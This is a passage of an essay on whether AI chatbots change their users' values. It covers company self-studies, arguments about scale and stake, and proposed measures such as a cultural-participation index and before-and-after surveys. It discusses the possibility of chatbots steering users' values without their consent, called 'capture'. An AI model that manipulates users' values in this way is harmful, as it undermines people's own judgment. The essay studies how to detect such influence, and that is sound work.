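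Anthropic was also studying its own product, with its own models as judges. It published unflattering results, but outsiders cannot check the ratings against the conversations. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that companies often choose the questions their analyses address. In a pilot that spring, it let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic could not block inconvenient findings, but the researchers saw only categories and percentages, not the conversations themselves. The three groups studied collaboration, users' feelings and productivity, so none tested whether Claude changes values.

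### Is AI different from other cultural influences?

All culture shapes people's values without their consent. Nobody chooses a first language, and children absorb their parents' religion long before they can assess it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves observe that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. If values were legitimate only when people had consented to acquire them, nobody's values would be legitimate. On this view, a chatbot that makes its users slightly more individualist influences them as schools and novels always have.

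One reply is that AI's influence is larger in scale and more concentrated. Suppose that 10,000 priests, aunts and doctors give advice, and that each leans independently in some direction by about 0.1 SD. Their leanings mostly cancel out, leaving an average lean of about 0.1/√10,000, or 0.001 SD. If all their listeners instead consult one model with a lean of 0.1 SD, that lean does not cancel out. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) adds that the power to measure and steer culture now lies with the few companies and states that can afford the most advanced models. But state churches and national broadcasters such as Brazil's Rede Globo also had concentrated influence over whole populations. Concentration is a reason to treat AI companies with the suspicion long directed at media monopolies, but it does not make AI a different kind of influence.

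The other reply is that AI has no human stake in the result. A chatbot loses nothing if its advice goes badly, whereas an aunt who urges her niece to take her father in has to live in the same family afterwards, and a village that adopts a ruinous custom suffers for it. This reply is closer to the core of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since they think culture has stayed tolerable because the people who carried it suffered when it did harm. But advertisers and colonial governments also shaped the values of people whose lives they did not share, so a missing stake is not unique to AI either. For now, companies need customers, and people decide which ideas to repeat. The reply will become stronger if AI systems increasingly produce culture for one another.

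### What to record beside the shift

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much widely consumed content people still create and how common and deep relationships with AI become. Sahoo combines similar measures into an index for each country:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

The first three scores measure how far people, rather than AI, make culture, choose what spreads and talk to one another. The fourth compares the diversity of AI's output with that of human work. The four scores' weights add up to 1, and Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies to help set them. With equal weights, a fall in the participation score from 80% to 40% would lower the index by only 10 points, so the separate scores matter more than the total. Sahoo wants regulators to investigate a sharp fall in any one of them. The production score would be hard to calculate while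 detectors disagree about how much text AI writes.

Surveys should also record how people came to change. Panel members whose priorities have changed could explain why, hear the best case for their earlier view and answer the questions again. They could report whether a person or a chatbot first raised the idea, which other sources they consulted, and whether anyone close to them disagreed. Developers could publish the date and purpose of each change to how their models give personal advice.

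Researchers have to ask some questions before any change occurs. They could ask panel members now how they would feel about caring less for family and more for career in five years, and which kinds of influence they would accept. Later, they could ask those whose priorities had moved that way what they thought of the change.

| View before the change | View after the change | Most natural reading |
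|---|---|---|
| would welcome it | approves | legitimate, if the means were ones they had accepted |
| would welcome it | regrets it | they got what they wanted and were disappointed |
| would regard it as a loss | regrets it | strong evidence of unwanted influence |
| would regard it as a loss | approves | either persuasion or capture |

The people in the last row are the hardest to judge. Researchers would have to judge them from the other records: what reasons they were given, whether those reasons held up against the opposing case, and whether the people had anyone to consult besides the chatbot.
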